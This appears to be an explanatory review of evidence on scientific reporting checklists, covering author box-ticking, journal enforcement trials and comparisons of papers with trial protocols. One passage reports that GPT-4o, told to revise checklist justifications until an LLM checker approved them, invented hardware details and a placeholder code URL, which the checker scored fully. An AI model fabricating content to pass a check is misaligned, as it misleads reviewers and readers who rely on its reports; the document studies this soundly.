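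The one clear improvement is that readers are more likely to learn what the mice ate, which does little to help them decide whether to believe a result. In about four papers out of five, they still can't tell whether the person who measured the results knew which mice had received the drug.

### What authors write in the checklist

Hair's trial assessed the papers but not the checklists, so it doesn't show what those 301 authors claimed. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo (2018) examined such claims directly in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...*. They randomly selected 12 randomised trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*, three journals that require a CONSORT checklist and publish it alongside the paper.

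Six of the 12 trials needed a specialised version of the CONSORT checklist. Three, for example, had assigned whole groups, such as clinics or schools, instead of individuals, and CONSORT has a separate version for such trials. None of the six used the right version, although all the versions had been available for years.

For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues compared the checklist with the paper on six items that matter for judging bias, including randomisation, allocation concealment and blinding. Only one paper matched its checklist on all six items. The worst mismatches were in how the researchers had produced and concealed the random order.

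In one of these trials, the authors indicated on the checklist that they had reported allocation concealment. The paper says that two of the researchers made a card for each possible order of the test conditions, and that someone picked a card blindly for each participant. The reader can't tell whether anything kept the assignment hidden, or whether the team drew the card before treatment and stuck to it. If the researcher could put back an awkward card and draw another, the allocation wasn't concealed. Another paper says that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope containing the treatment, but doesn't explain how anyone produced a random order.

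Six papers are too few to give a reliable rate. If half of all such checklists matched their papers throughout, a sample of six would still contain one match or none about 11% of the time. The comparison was also strict in one respect. Blanco and colleagues counted an item as only partly consistent if the information appeared somewhere other than the place listed on the checklist, even though the checklists dated from submission and the papers from after peer review. The sample does show that a false or careless entry can survive peer review at journals that publish the checklist. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of a completed form reassures editors and reviewers.

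### Authors who say they followed a guideline

Often readers get no checklist, only a sentence in the methods section such as "We followed PRISMA 2020". Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, tested how reliable such statements are. From a random sample of recent records, they found 222 systematic reviews of treatments in which the authors cited some version of PRISMA. A third didn't specify the version, and 67 cited the 2020 one.

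Those 67 reviews satisfied an average of 42.64% of the PRISMA 2020 items, ranging from 14% to 76%. Nearly all explained why the review was needed and declared competing interests. Only eight adequately described their search strategy, and only five reported how they had assessed the certainty of the evidence. As in the animal studies, authors did best on items that were easy to write and had little to do with bias.

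The 42.64% is low partly because of the scoring. Ivaldi and colleagues used the expanded version of the checklist, which breaks each item into essential elements, and a review had to report all of an item's elements to get the point. An item that didn't apply counted as a failure unless the authors had said it didn't apply. One person scored each review and a second checked the scores. Even allowing for the strict scoring, none of the 67 reviews contained all the items on the list, so the sentence "We followed PRISMA 2020" was not evidence that a review did. The study has no comparison group, so authors who cite PRISMA may still report more than authors who don't.

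Botos (2018), in *Reported use of reporting guidelines among JNCI*, compared submissions to the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* (JNCI) with and without a declared reporting guideline. The journal asked authors at submission whether they had used one, and for about half of 2,209 submissions they said yes. Peer reviewers, who could not see these answers, separately rated how well each paper adhered to guidelines and how clearly it presented its work. Papers with a declared guideline averaged 3.1 for adherence, against 2.9 for the rest, and both groups averaged 3.3 for clarity. Editors were no more likely to accept papers with a declared guideline.

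A difference of 0.2 is modest, and the scale was odd. Botos scored "not applicable" as 0, "fair" as 1, "poor" as 2 and "good" as 3, up to 5 for "outstanding". A poor paper scored higher than a fair one, and reviewers who thought no guideline applied to a paper gave it 0, which lowered the average. Researchers would naturally have declared no guideline for such papers, and that alone could account for the difference. The study is therefore weak evidence that declaring a guideline is associated with better reporting.

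### Four reasons for the same entry

Box-ticking means marking a checklist item as satisfied when the report omits what the item asks for or includes it only in form. Authors can do this for several reasons, not only the laziness or dishonesty that the word suggests. Suppose the migraine clinic kept its list of assignments in the nurse's desk. For the checklist item on allocation concealment, its authors write "page 6", where the only relevant sentence is "A computer generated the random order."

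Authors may report on a checklist that allocation was concealed when a nurse could see the list. They may have misread the item and thought that a computer-generated order counts as a concealed one. They may have understood the item but first opened the checklist on the day of submission, when it was too late to conceal the list. They may have been tired and written "page 6" beside every methods item. Or they may have known that the nurse could see the list and hoped that the reviewers wouldn't find out. The entry looks the same in all four cases, so researchers who want to know the reason have to ask the authors.

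*What influences researchers when using reporting guidelines?*, a thesis chapter by Harwood, brings together 18 studies that used interviews, focus groups, surveys and writing exercises. These studies often found that researchers misread the guidance. In a study of SQUIRE, a guideline for reports on improving healthcare, some people took the word "theory" to mean the way a change was supposed to work, and others took it to mean a brand of management method. In a writing exercise with the same guideline, participants said they had fully used an item, but their text showed that they had often understood it differently from its developers. Harwood explains in a companion chapter on 22 surveys that such misunderstandings are easy to miss, because surveys often ask whether the guidance is easy to understand, and a person who has confidently misunderstood it will answer yes. Some authors also never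 open the long explanatory document and work only from the checklist, where each item is a line or two.

Authors may skip a checklist item because of how it is worded. The 2010 CONSORT item on blinding began with "If done". Blanco and colleagues thought that authors might therefore skip it if their trial was unblinded, instead of reporting that nobody was blinded, and suggested deleting the phrase. The 2025 version doesn't include it.

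Many of the comments Harwood collected mentioned filling in the checklist late. Researchers who used a guideline while planning a study tended to describe it as habitual and helpful. Those who first encountered it as a form at submission called it "arduous" or a "stupid exercise". By then, some could not report an item because they had not done the step it covered. One Norwegian trial had no registration number because it had started before registration was customary in Norway. Others had the information but had reached the word limit, or had included it until a reviewer or editor asked them to cut it.

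The tedium of a checklist matters more when authors expect nothing to come of filling it in. One researcher, who had never known an editor or reviewer to question a claim to have met every STROBE criterion, called the checklist "additional administrative busywork". Others said they were more likely to comply if they thought the journal would enforce the requirement. On this account, it is reasonable for authors to skim a form that no one at the journal reads. Authors in Hair's trial couldn't know whether anyone at PLOS ONE would read theirs, but many had probably filled in such forms before.

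Deliberate overclaiming is the hardest of the four to study, because few people will admit to it in a survey. Harwood found evidence of a motive, however. Some researchers worried that reviewers would judge them for openly reporting that they hadn't done something. One warned that a strictly worded item could "force people to lie/mislead by asking a question they cannot answer". The suggested remedy was to tell authors what to write in that case, for example that no protocol is publicly available.

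In a study of 11 researchers who tried out a revised ARRIVE checklist, some noted in the checklist that they had not used randomisation or blinding, but left this out of the paper. Harwood couldn't tell whether they wanted to save space or to avoid drawing attention to a weakness. The raters in Hair's trial never saw the checklists. If authors in that trial also disclosed such omissions only in the checklist, the request for a checklist prompted more disclosure than the scores recorded, though in a place where most readers wouldn't look.

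None of this shows what share of false entries each cause produces. Most of the 18 studies were surveys with a small space for comments, which people with a complaint are probably more likely to fill in. Harwood did not rank the themes by frequency because each study had asked different questions. The researchers who drew cards seem to have misunderstood the item, since they probably wouldn't have described the cards if they were trying to deceive. The rise in husbandry reporting suggests that many authors read the checklist and acted on it where they still could.

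The remedy for a wrong checklist answer depends on why the author gave it. Clearer wording helps authors who misread an item but doesn't stop those who lie. Giving researchers the checklist before the study starts could change how they run it, for example by prompting them to keep the allocation list out of the nurse's desk. Only comparing the answers with the paper will catch a tired author's mistakes, and even that will miss a lie repeated in the paper.

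### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and several of the largest now require a checklist. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of a sentence or two. According to the form's instructions, which *Lost in the Request* (2026) reproduces, the organisers will reject any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it, and reviewers will treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. This puts more pressure on authors than PLOS ONE's email did, and the justifications record how they respond to it.

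The most favourable evidence comes from *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), an analysis of 10,405 responses to a checklist that conferences on natural language processing, the computer processing of human language, introduced in 2020. After its introduction, more papers reported information such as summary statistics and the settings used to train a model. The study compared papers from before and after the change, without a randomised control group, so reporting may have been improving anyway. The result is still more encouraging than Hair's, perhaps partly because researchers who have trained a model usually still have the settings on file and can easily report them.

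Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. The answers may not have influenced reviewers, because careful researchers can truthfully answer "yes" more often and probably write better papers. But an author who hears of the finding has a reason to answer "yes" whenever the answer is debatable.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied a later checklist, using the forms that EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference, made public for its accepted papers. Some questions depend on others. For example, an author who answers "no" to having used or created any datasets, code or models can't sensibly answer "yes" to having documented them. Yet 281 of the 1,809 checklists in the main track (15.5%) had at least one contradiction of this kind, which an author would notice by reading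 the form through once. The abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match the counts in the paper.

Authors who answered "no" to one of the dependent questions were supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such answers, 213 had no explanation and 721 had one of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao class these answers, 44.9% of the total, as inadequate. They acknowledge that length is a crude measure. Ten words are enough to explain that the authors used an AI tool only to correct grammar, and a longer answer can be uninformative. Blank answers are harder to excuse, and they were most common on the question about potential risks of the work, where 17% of the authors who answered "no" gave no reason.

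Authors who answered "yes" also cited a section of their paper. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether those sections contained what the question asked for, but they came across some that didn't. For example, some authors cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of risks to other people when it covered only technical shortcomings. Blanco's sample, from a different field and seven years earlier, had the same problem with page numbers.

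### A better checklist for the same paper

If authors fill in the checklist carelessly, software could review their answers before they submit. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built such a tool for NeurIPS 2024 and described it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). For each of the 15 questions, the language model GPT-4 received the full paper and the author's answer and justification. It then wrote a review and marked the question as either raising no significant concerns or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

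They used the tool 234 times in a year when the conference received 17,491 papers, so these were volunteers with an unusual interest in checklists or language models. Every submission got a "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. In a later summary, *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues report that 59 of 65 authors had expected the tool to be useful and 46 found it useful afterwards. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate, often because it asked for something already in the paper, and that it was too strict.

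The changes authors made are more informative than whether they liked the tool. In the survey, 35 authors described specific changes they had made or planned. Fourteen of them meant to improve the justifications on the checklist, and six meant to add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. On 40 occasions, authors put the same paper through the tool twice. In 39 of these, they had rewritten at least one justification, usually more than six, and over half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. In 22, they had also changed an answer, typically just one.

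Goldberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tool prompted authors to make substantive revisions. It may have, but they compared the checklists in the resubmissions, not the papers. Authors who wrote a longer justification may also have added to the paper, but the survey answers suggest that more often they changed only the checklist.

The team then tested whether better justifications alone could raise the tool's scores. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the original checklists from all 234 submissions and told it to revise the justifications in response to the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. It had three attempts at each checklist, the same number that authors had. The team had the tool score the best versions several times because its scoring was inconsistent. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The unchanged papers would have looked more compliant to a conference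 that used the tool to screen submissions.

Some of the improvement could have come from honest clarification, such as pointing to the right section. But when the researchers read the new justifications, they found that GPT-4o had also made things up. It described computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or the original checklist, and it gave a placeholder web address for the authors' code. The tool gave these justifications full marks, although it had access to the whole paper and could have found that the hardware wasn't there. It therefore failed even at the limited job of comparing the checklist with the paper.

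A stricter tool could catch that trick, but fabrication would remain a problem. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), this kind of assistant checks whether a paper claims to report something such as error bars, and an author who has fabricated the results can make that claim as easily as anyone else.

Unlike the rest of the evidence on authors' behaviour, the GPT-4o test concerns text that an AI system wrote to satisfy a list of requirements. It doesn't show how often a model would invent such details unprompted, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to get past the checker. People who tell an AI agent to keep revising its report until it passes an automatic checklist are giving it a similar task, perhaps without meaning to.

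## What changes when editors and reviewers check the items

Editors who want complete reports can do more than collect a filled-in checklist. The mildest step is to endorse a guideline, which may mean only adding a line to the instructions to authors. They can also remind peer reviewers to look for particular items, have a trained person compare each manuscript with its checklist, or hold a paper back until it includes the items. Each step takes the journal more effort than the one before, and researchers have studied the easier steps on far more papers than the more demanding ones.

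### Endorsement

The evidence that the CONSORT 2025 statement cites for endorsement comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarise the review in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. Trial reports in endorsing journals did better on most outcomes, but only five of the 27 differences were statistically significant. The reviewers had set a strict 1% threshold for significance because many of the evaluations were weak.

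The risk ratio for each item is the share of reports that cover it in endorsing journals divided by the share in other journals. The ratio was 1.81 for allocation concealment, 1.61 for how the researchers chose the sample size, and 1.59 for how they produced the random order. If 30% of reports in other journals described concealment, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that 54% did in endorsing journals. The ratio for the description of the treatments was 1.0, so endorsement made no visible difference there. The concealment estimate is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.25 to 2.61.

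None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also employ statisticians or attract more experienced researchers, and either could explain the ratios. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out which endorsing journals checked that authors had followed the guideline, so the ratios combine results from journals that enforced it and journals that only mentioned it. Three of the five authors had led the development of CONSORT, though they acknowledge these weaknesses.

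Comparing the same journals before and after they endorse a checklist avoids the differences between journals, but reporting may have been improving anyway. *Use of the CONSORT Statement and Quality of Reports of Randomized Trials* (Moher, Jones and Lepage, 2001) compared trial reports from 1994 and 1998 in three journals that adopted CONSORT in between (*BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) and one that did not (the *New England Journal of Medicine*). The share of reports that left allocation concealment unclear fell by 22 percentage points, from 61%, in the adopting journals and by 8 points, from 69%, in the other journal. That 14-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the comparison journal supplied only 63 reports. The result for the whole checklist was clearer. Reports in the adopting journals gained an average of 3.7 items out of 40, against 0.8 in the comparison journal.

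Much less is known about other guidelines. Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014), in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement*, looked for evaluations of 101 of them, found some for only nine, and could analyse the data for seven. Almost no item showed a significant difference between endorsing and other journals, although the total score for PRISMA did. The typical comparison covered only 85 studies, so it could have missed a worthwhile effect. Before-and-after comparisons typically covered only 20. In seven of the ten before-and-after evaluations, some of the "before" papers were older than the guideline itself, so any improvement might have come from the guideline's publication rather than the journal's endorsement.

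Even explicit instructions can have little effect. The American Physiological Society updated its instructions to authors in 2016 and 2018, after an audit criticised reporting in one of its journals, the *Journal of Neurophysiology*. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. Several practices had stayed the same or become worse, and 40% of the papers didn't define the threshold for calling a result significant.

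### Reminding the reviewers

Peer reviewers already read the manuscript closely, so a journal might hope that an email would be enough to get them to check its reporting too. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of this approach. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an extra email that listed ten important and often poorly reported items, briefly explained each one, and asked them to check for the items and request any that were missing. Raters who did not know which group each paper belonged to then scored the published papers.

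The first trial used ten CONSORT items and included 510 manuscripts at seven journals, which published 243 of them. The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had been reminded of them and 66.6% when they had not, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial used SPIRIT items and included 178 published trial protocols from *BMJ Open*, which adequately reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it. Both groups of protocols did not adequately report more than half of the items, so there was room for improvement.

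Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and busy, may not want another task, and that many know the guidelines no better than authors do. Some may have missed the email, which arrived separately from the journal's instructions. Reviewers may also have asked for the missing items, and authors may have ignored them. The published papers don't include the reviewers' comments, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

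An earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, had a similar result. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) separately tested adding a statistical reviewer and suggesting that clinical reviewers use a checklist. Adding the statistician improved the papers, but suggesting a checklist had no detectable benefit.

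People assigned to look for omissions can find them. According to *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers who were trained and given an online CONSORT tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual processes did. The study did not measure whether authors then corrected their papers.

### Sending authors specific requests

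In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), Blanco, Schroter and colleagues randomised 24 trial reports at *BMJ Open* to ordinary peer review alone or with an added check by David Blanco, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well. He used the authors' submitted checklist to look for eight items that matter for judging bias. He then wrote requests, such as to specify who was blinded instead of just calling the trial "double-blind", and the editor sent them to the authors with the other reviews.

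*BMJ Open* already required a CONSORT checklist, and all 24 manuscripts included one. But two raters who did not know which group each manuscript was in found that, before review, the manuscripts adequately reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items. The comparison is therefore between a checklist that somebody used and one that the journal only collected, as PLOS ONE did in the ARRIVE trial.

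After revision, manuscripts averaged 7.0 of the eight items with the extra check and 5.7 without it. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine manuscripts revised after the extra check, six reached all eight items and two more improved. Only three of the nine in the other group improved, by one or two items each. The largest differences were in how authors defined their outcomes and reported allocation concealment, blinding and results.

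The journal rejected three manuscripts from each group after the first review, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of them eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. This rule is odd, since a manuscript that reported two items counted as if it had ended with six. But the result doesn't depend on it, because the difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 revised manuscripts alone. The difference disappeared only under the extreme assumption that the three rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved and the three in the other group would have become perfect.

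A gain of 1.43 items out of eight is about 18 percentage points, compared with less than three from reminding reviewers. The comparison is rough because the items and samples differed, though *BMJ Open* took part in this trial and both of Speich's. The specific request probably matters, because an author can overlook a general instruction to follow CONSORT more easily than a numbered request in the decision letter.

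The raters scored what the revised manuscripts contained and could not check whether it was true. Blanco's requests came with model sentences from the CONSORT explanatory paper, including one that names the software used to create a random order. That example shows an honest author what is missing, but an author who would rather not describe what was actually done can adapt the sentence instead.

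The effect was smaller in a larger trial at *Medicina Clínica*. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) allocated 92 papers to ordinary review alone or with an additional review by a senior statistician, who went through the relevant guideline and made an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper. Most of the papers were observational studies, and only five were randomised trials. Three junior statisticians rated the papers before and after revision on a five-point scale for the quality of the report, "not the quality of the research itself".

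The additional review raised the overall rating by 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so the main result was not statistically significant. The rating improved for 43% of the papers with the additional review and 20% of those without it. Four papers in the ordinary-review group received the additional review by mistake. When the researchers counted these in the additional-review group, the effect rose to 0.33 and became significant, but regrouping papers by the review they received weakens the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

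*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combines this trial with the 2007 trial of suggesting a checklist and reports no clear effect of using checklists in peer review. The combined result is hard to interpret because reviewers in one trial were only encouraged to use a checklist, while in the other a statistician worked through one.

Blanco took an average of 87 minutes to check eight items in each manuscript, and the statistician at *Medicina Clínica* spent about 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 writing the review. A language model could do this much faster, but the models in He's study were weakest at finding omissions, which is the purpose of the check.

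### Holding the paper back

None of these randomised trials tested a rule that holds a paper back until it reports every item. The nearest evidence comes from the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics*, whose editors began assessing the reporting of every trial in 2011. *Active implementation strategy of CONSORT adherence by a dental specialty journal* (Pandis, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) compared trials from before and after the change. In 20 trials published between 2007 and 2009, the median item was complete in 40% of reports. After the change, every published trial reported 33 of the 37 CONSORT entries. The other four covered events that may never happen in a trial, such as a change to its methods or an early stop, so they may not have applied to these reports.

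That is close to full adherence, which almost no other study has found. But the journal had published only seven trials by the time of the study, out of 42 it received in the period and 23 it considered for publication. Some of the improvement may have come from selecting papers and some from several years passing. Still, a rise this large is hard to attribute to these two factors alone, and it suggests that journals can achieve near-complete reporting if editors insist on it.

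### Done, or reported as not done

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require life sciences authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. It included the four items that a group of researchers had named as the most important for judging animal experiments: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals or data. Authors could satisfy any of the first three by stating that they had not done it.

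*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 443 papers from these journals with 436 on similar topics from other publishers. Both groups include papers from before and after the change. A member of the team blacked out dates, authors and other clues before trained raters scored the papers. Among the Nature journals' papers on animal experiments, none of 203 complied fully on all four matters before the change, and 31 of 189 (16%) did afterwards. In the other journals, one paper did so in each period.

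The 16% compliance rate was far below the researchers' 80% target, but a paper counted as compliant only if it satisfied all four requirements. The gains on the individual requirements were much larger. The table separates papers that reported using a safeguard from those that complied in another way, with percentages recalculated from the study's counts.

| Nature journals, animal experiments | Before | After |
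|---|---|---|
| Blinding: reported as done | 4% | 23% |
| Blinding: reported as not done | 2% | 40% |
| Blinding: no statement | 94% | 38% |
| Sample size calculation: reported as done | 2% | 15% |
| Sample size calculation: reported as not done | 2% | 49% |
| Sample size calculation: no statement | 96% | 36% |
| Randomisation: method described | 2% | 11% |
| Randomisation: other statement | 8% | 57% |
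| Randomisation: no statement | 90% | 32% |

Compliance on blinding rose by 57 percentage points, with 19 coming from papers that reported blinding and 38 from papers that reported not blinding. For sample size calculations, nearly four-fifths of the gain came from papers that reported not doing one. The randomisation figures are harder to interpret. The researchers treat the "other statement" papers as reporting that the animals were not randomised, but they scored only whether a paper made a statement about randomisation. Some of these papers may have mentioned random assignment without giving a method.

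Before the change, readers of a Nature journal could almost never tell whether the person measuring the mice knew which ones had received the drug. Afterwards they usually could, and they could trust the result less if that person knew. Compliance on blinding rose from 6% to 63%, but this is not evidence of a tenfold increase in blinded experiments, because papers also complied by reporting that they had not used blinding.

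The smaller rise, from 4% to 23%, doesn't show that more researchers blinded their experiments either. The later papers reached the journals between May 2013 and November 2014, and animal experiments take a long time to run and write up, so many of these experiments must have been finished or well under way when the journals announced the checklist. As with random assignment in the ARRIVE trial, some authors may only have started to report what they had always done, and others may have overstated it. The published papers show only that more authors reported these safeguards, although the researchers describe gains in experimental design that were "much more modest" than those in transparency.

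The share of papers on animal experiments that gave exact numbers of animals or samples also rose, from 46% to 69%, and the share that reported checking the assumptions of their statistical tests rose from 9% to 27%. Among papers using cell lines, reports of a recent test for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rose from 1% to 26%. Reporting of exclusions rose from 14% to 31%, less than the three items in the table. For exclusions, a statement that a safeguard wasn't used didn't count as reporting.

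It is uncertain how much of this was due to the checklist. The Nature journals have in-house editors, who may have started paying more attention to reporting at the same time, and the comparison papers came from 198 journals, most of them not very similar to the Nature journals. But nothing comparable happened in those journals, so something at the Nature journals probably caused the change. The researchers could not see the completed checklists, so they couldn't tell whether authors had left gaps that editors let through, or whether authors and editors thought a paper complied when the raters did not.

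A second evaluation, *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared papers in *Nature* and *Cell* from 2013 and 2015. Reporting of the animals' sex improved when the researchers combined the two journals, but not significantly in either journal alone, so they doubted that the checklist was the only cause.

### Whether the next study changes

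By the time the migraine clinic submits its report, the nurse has assigned all 200 patients. An editor can get the clinic to report that the list was in her desk, but it is too late to conceal it from her. The same applies to blinding and to choosing the sample size in advance. A late check can still improve one aspect of a study's quality, the analysis, provided the data still exist and the authors are willing to reanalyse them. For example, if the clinic left out the 25 patients who stopped taking the tablet, an editor's question about who was analysed could lead it to put them back and correct the result.

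The trial at *Medicina Clínica* gives some evidence of this limit. Authors followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than those based on guidelines, with average ratings of 3.08 and 2.70 on a five-point scale. Cobo and colleagues suggest that authors who hadn't known about the guidelines during the study may have found it hard to act on them afterwards. They add that authors may have preferred the more familiar suggestions or been overwhelmed by the number of requests. They conclude that authors need to know the requirements "at the very beginning of their study".

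Researchers who expect editors or reviewers to check the items might design their studies with the checklist in mind. A laboratory that has had to publish the sentence "the assessors were not blinded" may blind them in its next study, since coding the cages so that the assessor doesn't know which mice got the drug takes little effort. If this happens often, the main benefit of editorial checks would come in later studies, and a comparison of submitted and revised manuscripts would miss it.

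Some evidence suggests that authors write differently when they know a requirement in advance. The same orthodontics journal later asked trial authors to use subheadings that matched the CONSORT items. Koletsi, Fleming and colleagues compared 49 submissions that used the subheadings with 22 that did not (*The use of tailored subheadings was successful in enhancing compliance with CONSORT*, 2017). Reporting scores were 15 percentage points higher with the subheadings, before any editor or reviewer had commented. But authors chose whether to comply, and careful authors are more likely both to follow the format and to report their methods fully.

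Randomised trials of writing aids are less encouraging. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave authors templates with the guideline items built in, for use throughout the writing, and found no reliable evidence of more complete reporting. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a trial of an online tool that authors received at the revision stage, at journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a checklist. Blanco and colleagues report that this tool had no benefit either, although another online writing aid produced a moderate improvement. Authors receive all these aids when the study is over or nearly over, so any improvement would be in the writing and not in the research.

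There is even less evidence on whether checking changes how researchers conduct later studies. *Randomized clinical trials in dentistry* reports that the risk of bias in trials fell between 1955 and 2013. The researchers suggest that endorsement of CONSORT and compulsory trial registration could be responsible, but trial methods may have improved for other reasons, including better statistical training. Judging risk of bias from published reports also makes it hard to tell whether the trials improved or were just described better.

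Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, followed up the papers from two of the *Medicina Clínica* trials, but they measured how often other researchers cited those papers. Citations don't show whether a paper's authors designed their next study differently.

A direct test would randomise research groups instead of manuscripts. Journals would check every paper from half of the groups for a few years. Assessors would then look at the protocols and records of the groups' later studies to see whether they concealed allocation and blinded the people measuring results. The papers alone would not be enough, because groups that had been through the checks would also have learned what editors want reported.

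## Published reports compared with trial protocols

A trial's protocol sets out how the researchers will randomise the patients, how many they need and how they will analyse the results. It is usually more detailed than a journal article, and the researchers can't have shaped it to fit the results because they write it before they have any. Comparing it with the published paper is the best way to tell whether a method missing from the paper was never planned or just not reported.

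Testing whether adherence tracks quality is circular if both are judged from the published paper alone. Suppose a migraine clinic's paper never mentions allocation concealment. A reader who marks the report down for the omission will probably mark the trial down too, because she has no sign that anyone hid the allocation list. If she rates a hundred trials this way, low adherence will go with low quality ratings even if every clinic used a central computer to hide the list. The trial protocol may mention the computer even when the paper does not.

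Comparing a paper with its protocol checks the paper's statements against a record made independently of it. A rater who scores adherence to a reporting checklist checks only whether the paper includes a statement on each required item.

### Fifty-six trials by one cancer group

Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared published reports with protocols for trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of more than 260 American and Canadian institutions that runs cancer trials. They took every phase III trial (a large trial that compares treatments before doctors adopt one) that the group had closed since its foundation in 1968. Three of the 59 trials had never been published, which left 56 protocols and 58 papers. The group's statistical office verified the data the researchers extracted.

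| Method | Reported in the paper | Used, according to the trial group |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 24 of 58 (41%) | 58 (100%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 (69%) | 48 (83%) |
| Sample size calculation | 9 (16%) | 44 (76%) |
| Expected difference between treatments | 7 (12%) | 44 (76%) |
| Accepted risk of a false positive | 6 (10%) | 44 (76%) |
| Accepted risk of a false negative | 6 (10%) | 43 (74%) |
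| Description of dropouts | 53 (91%) | 53 (91%) |

The group concealed the allocation in every trial by randomising patients centrally, but most of the papers didn't mention it. (The abstract gives the share that did as 42%.)

Researchers calculate a sample size from the difference they expect and the risks of error they accept. They often accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which is a difference that appears by luck when the treatments are equally good, and a 20% risk of a false negative, which is a real difference that the trial misses. At those risks, if the migraine clinic expects the tablet to raise the share of patients who improve from 40% to 60%, it needs about 95 patients in each group, so its 200 patients are enough. If it expects a rise to only 50%, it needs nearly 400 in each group. A reader who knows the planned number can also notice when researchers stopped early, perhaps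 because the results looked good.

How much a gap in the paper revealed depended on the method. All 34 papers that left out concealment came from trials that had it. Of the 49 papers without a sample size calculation, 35 came from trials whose researchers had done one and 14 from trials whose researchers had not. Of the 18 papers that didn't report an intention-to-treat analysis, only eight came from trials that had used one. Suppose a reader assumed that the researchers had skipped whatever they didn't report. She would have been wrong every time about concealment, about seven times in ten about sample size, and less than half the time about the analysis. (These counts assume that the papers reporting a method were right.)

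Most of the extra information came from the protocols, which alone established whether allocation was concealed in each trial. A chart by Soares and colleagues shows that the protocols also raised the number of known sample size calculations from 9 to 40. The statistical office's check added the last four calculations and the eight additional intention-to-treat analyses. Two of the seven authors worked in that office, so the group was confirming its own work on those points.

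### Whether other trials are like these

Within the month, the *BMJ* published a reply by Handoll (2004), *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, subtitled "Quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines". Handoll welcomed the reminder that reporting and methods are different things, but objected that an "established, motivated, and informed group" is likely to have well-designed trials.

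The objection is a good one, because each of the group's protocols had to pass review by its members, its headquarters, an ethics board and the US National Cancer Institute before the trial could start. A hospital department running its first trial may have nobody to point out that the nurse shouldn't keep the list. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was select and may not represent other trials. They also cite an earlier study with the opposite result. Researchers in that study compared the reports of 63 breast cancer trials with what the investigators told them, and concluded that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods.

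A less selective sample comes from Denmark. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) covers 102 trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995, whoever ran them. For 96 of these trials, the published paper did not make clear whether the researchers had concealed the allocation. Of those 96 trials' protocols, 15 (16%) described adequate concealment, one described inadequate concealment, and the other 80 were also unclear.

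So the protocols confirm that at least 15 of the 96 trials planned adequate concealment and rule it out for only one, which means the true number could be anywhere from 15 to 95. Under looser criteria, which the researchers defined after the fact, 83 papers were unclear, and the protocols described adequate concealment for 33 of them (40%). That is still far below the share in the American cancer group, where every trial with an unclear paper had used a sound method. A protocol is only useful for this kind of check if it includes the relevant details.

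Researchers can also fill gaps in a published report by asking the people who ran the trial. Devereaux and colleagues (2004) got answers from the investigators of 98 trials. In 55% of the papers, the investigators hadn't reported whether they had concealed the allocation. When asked, 96% of those investigators said that they had.

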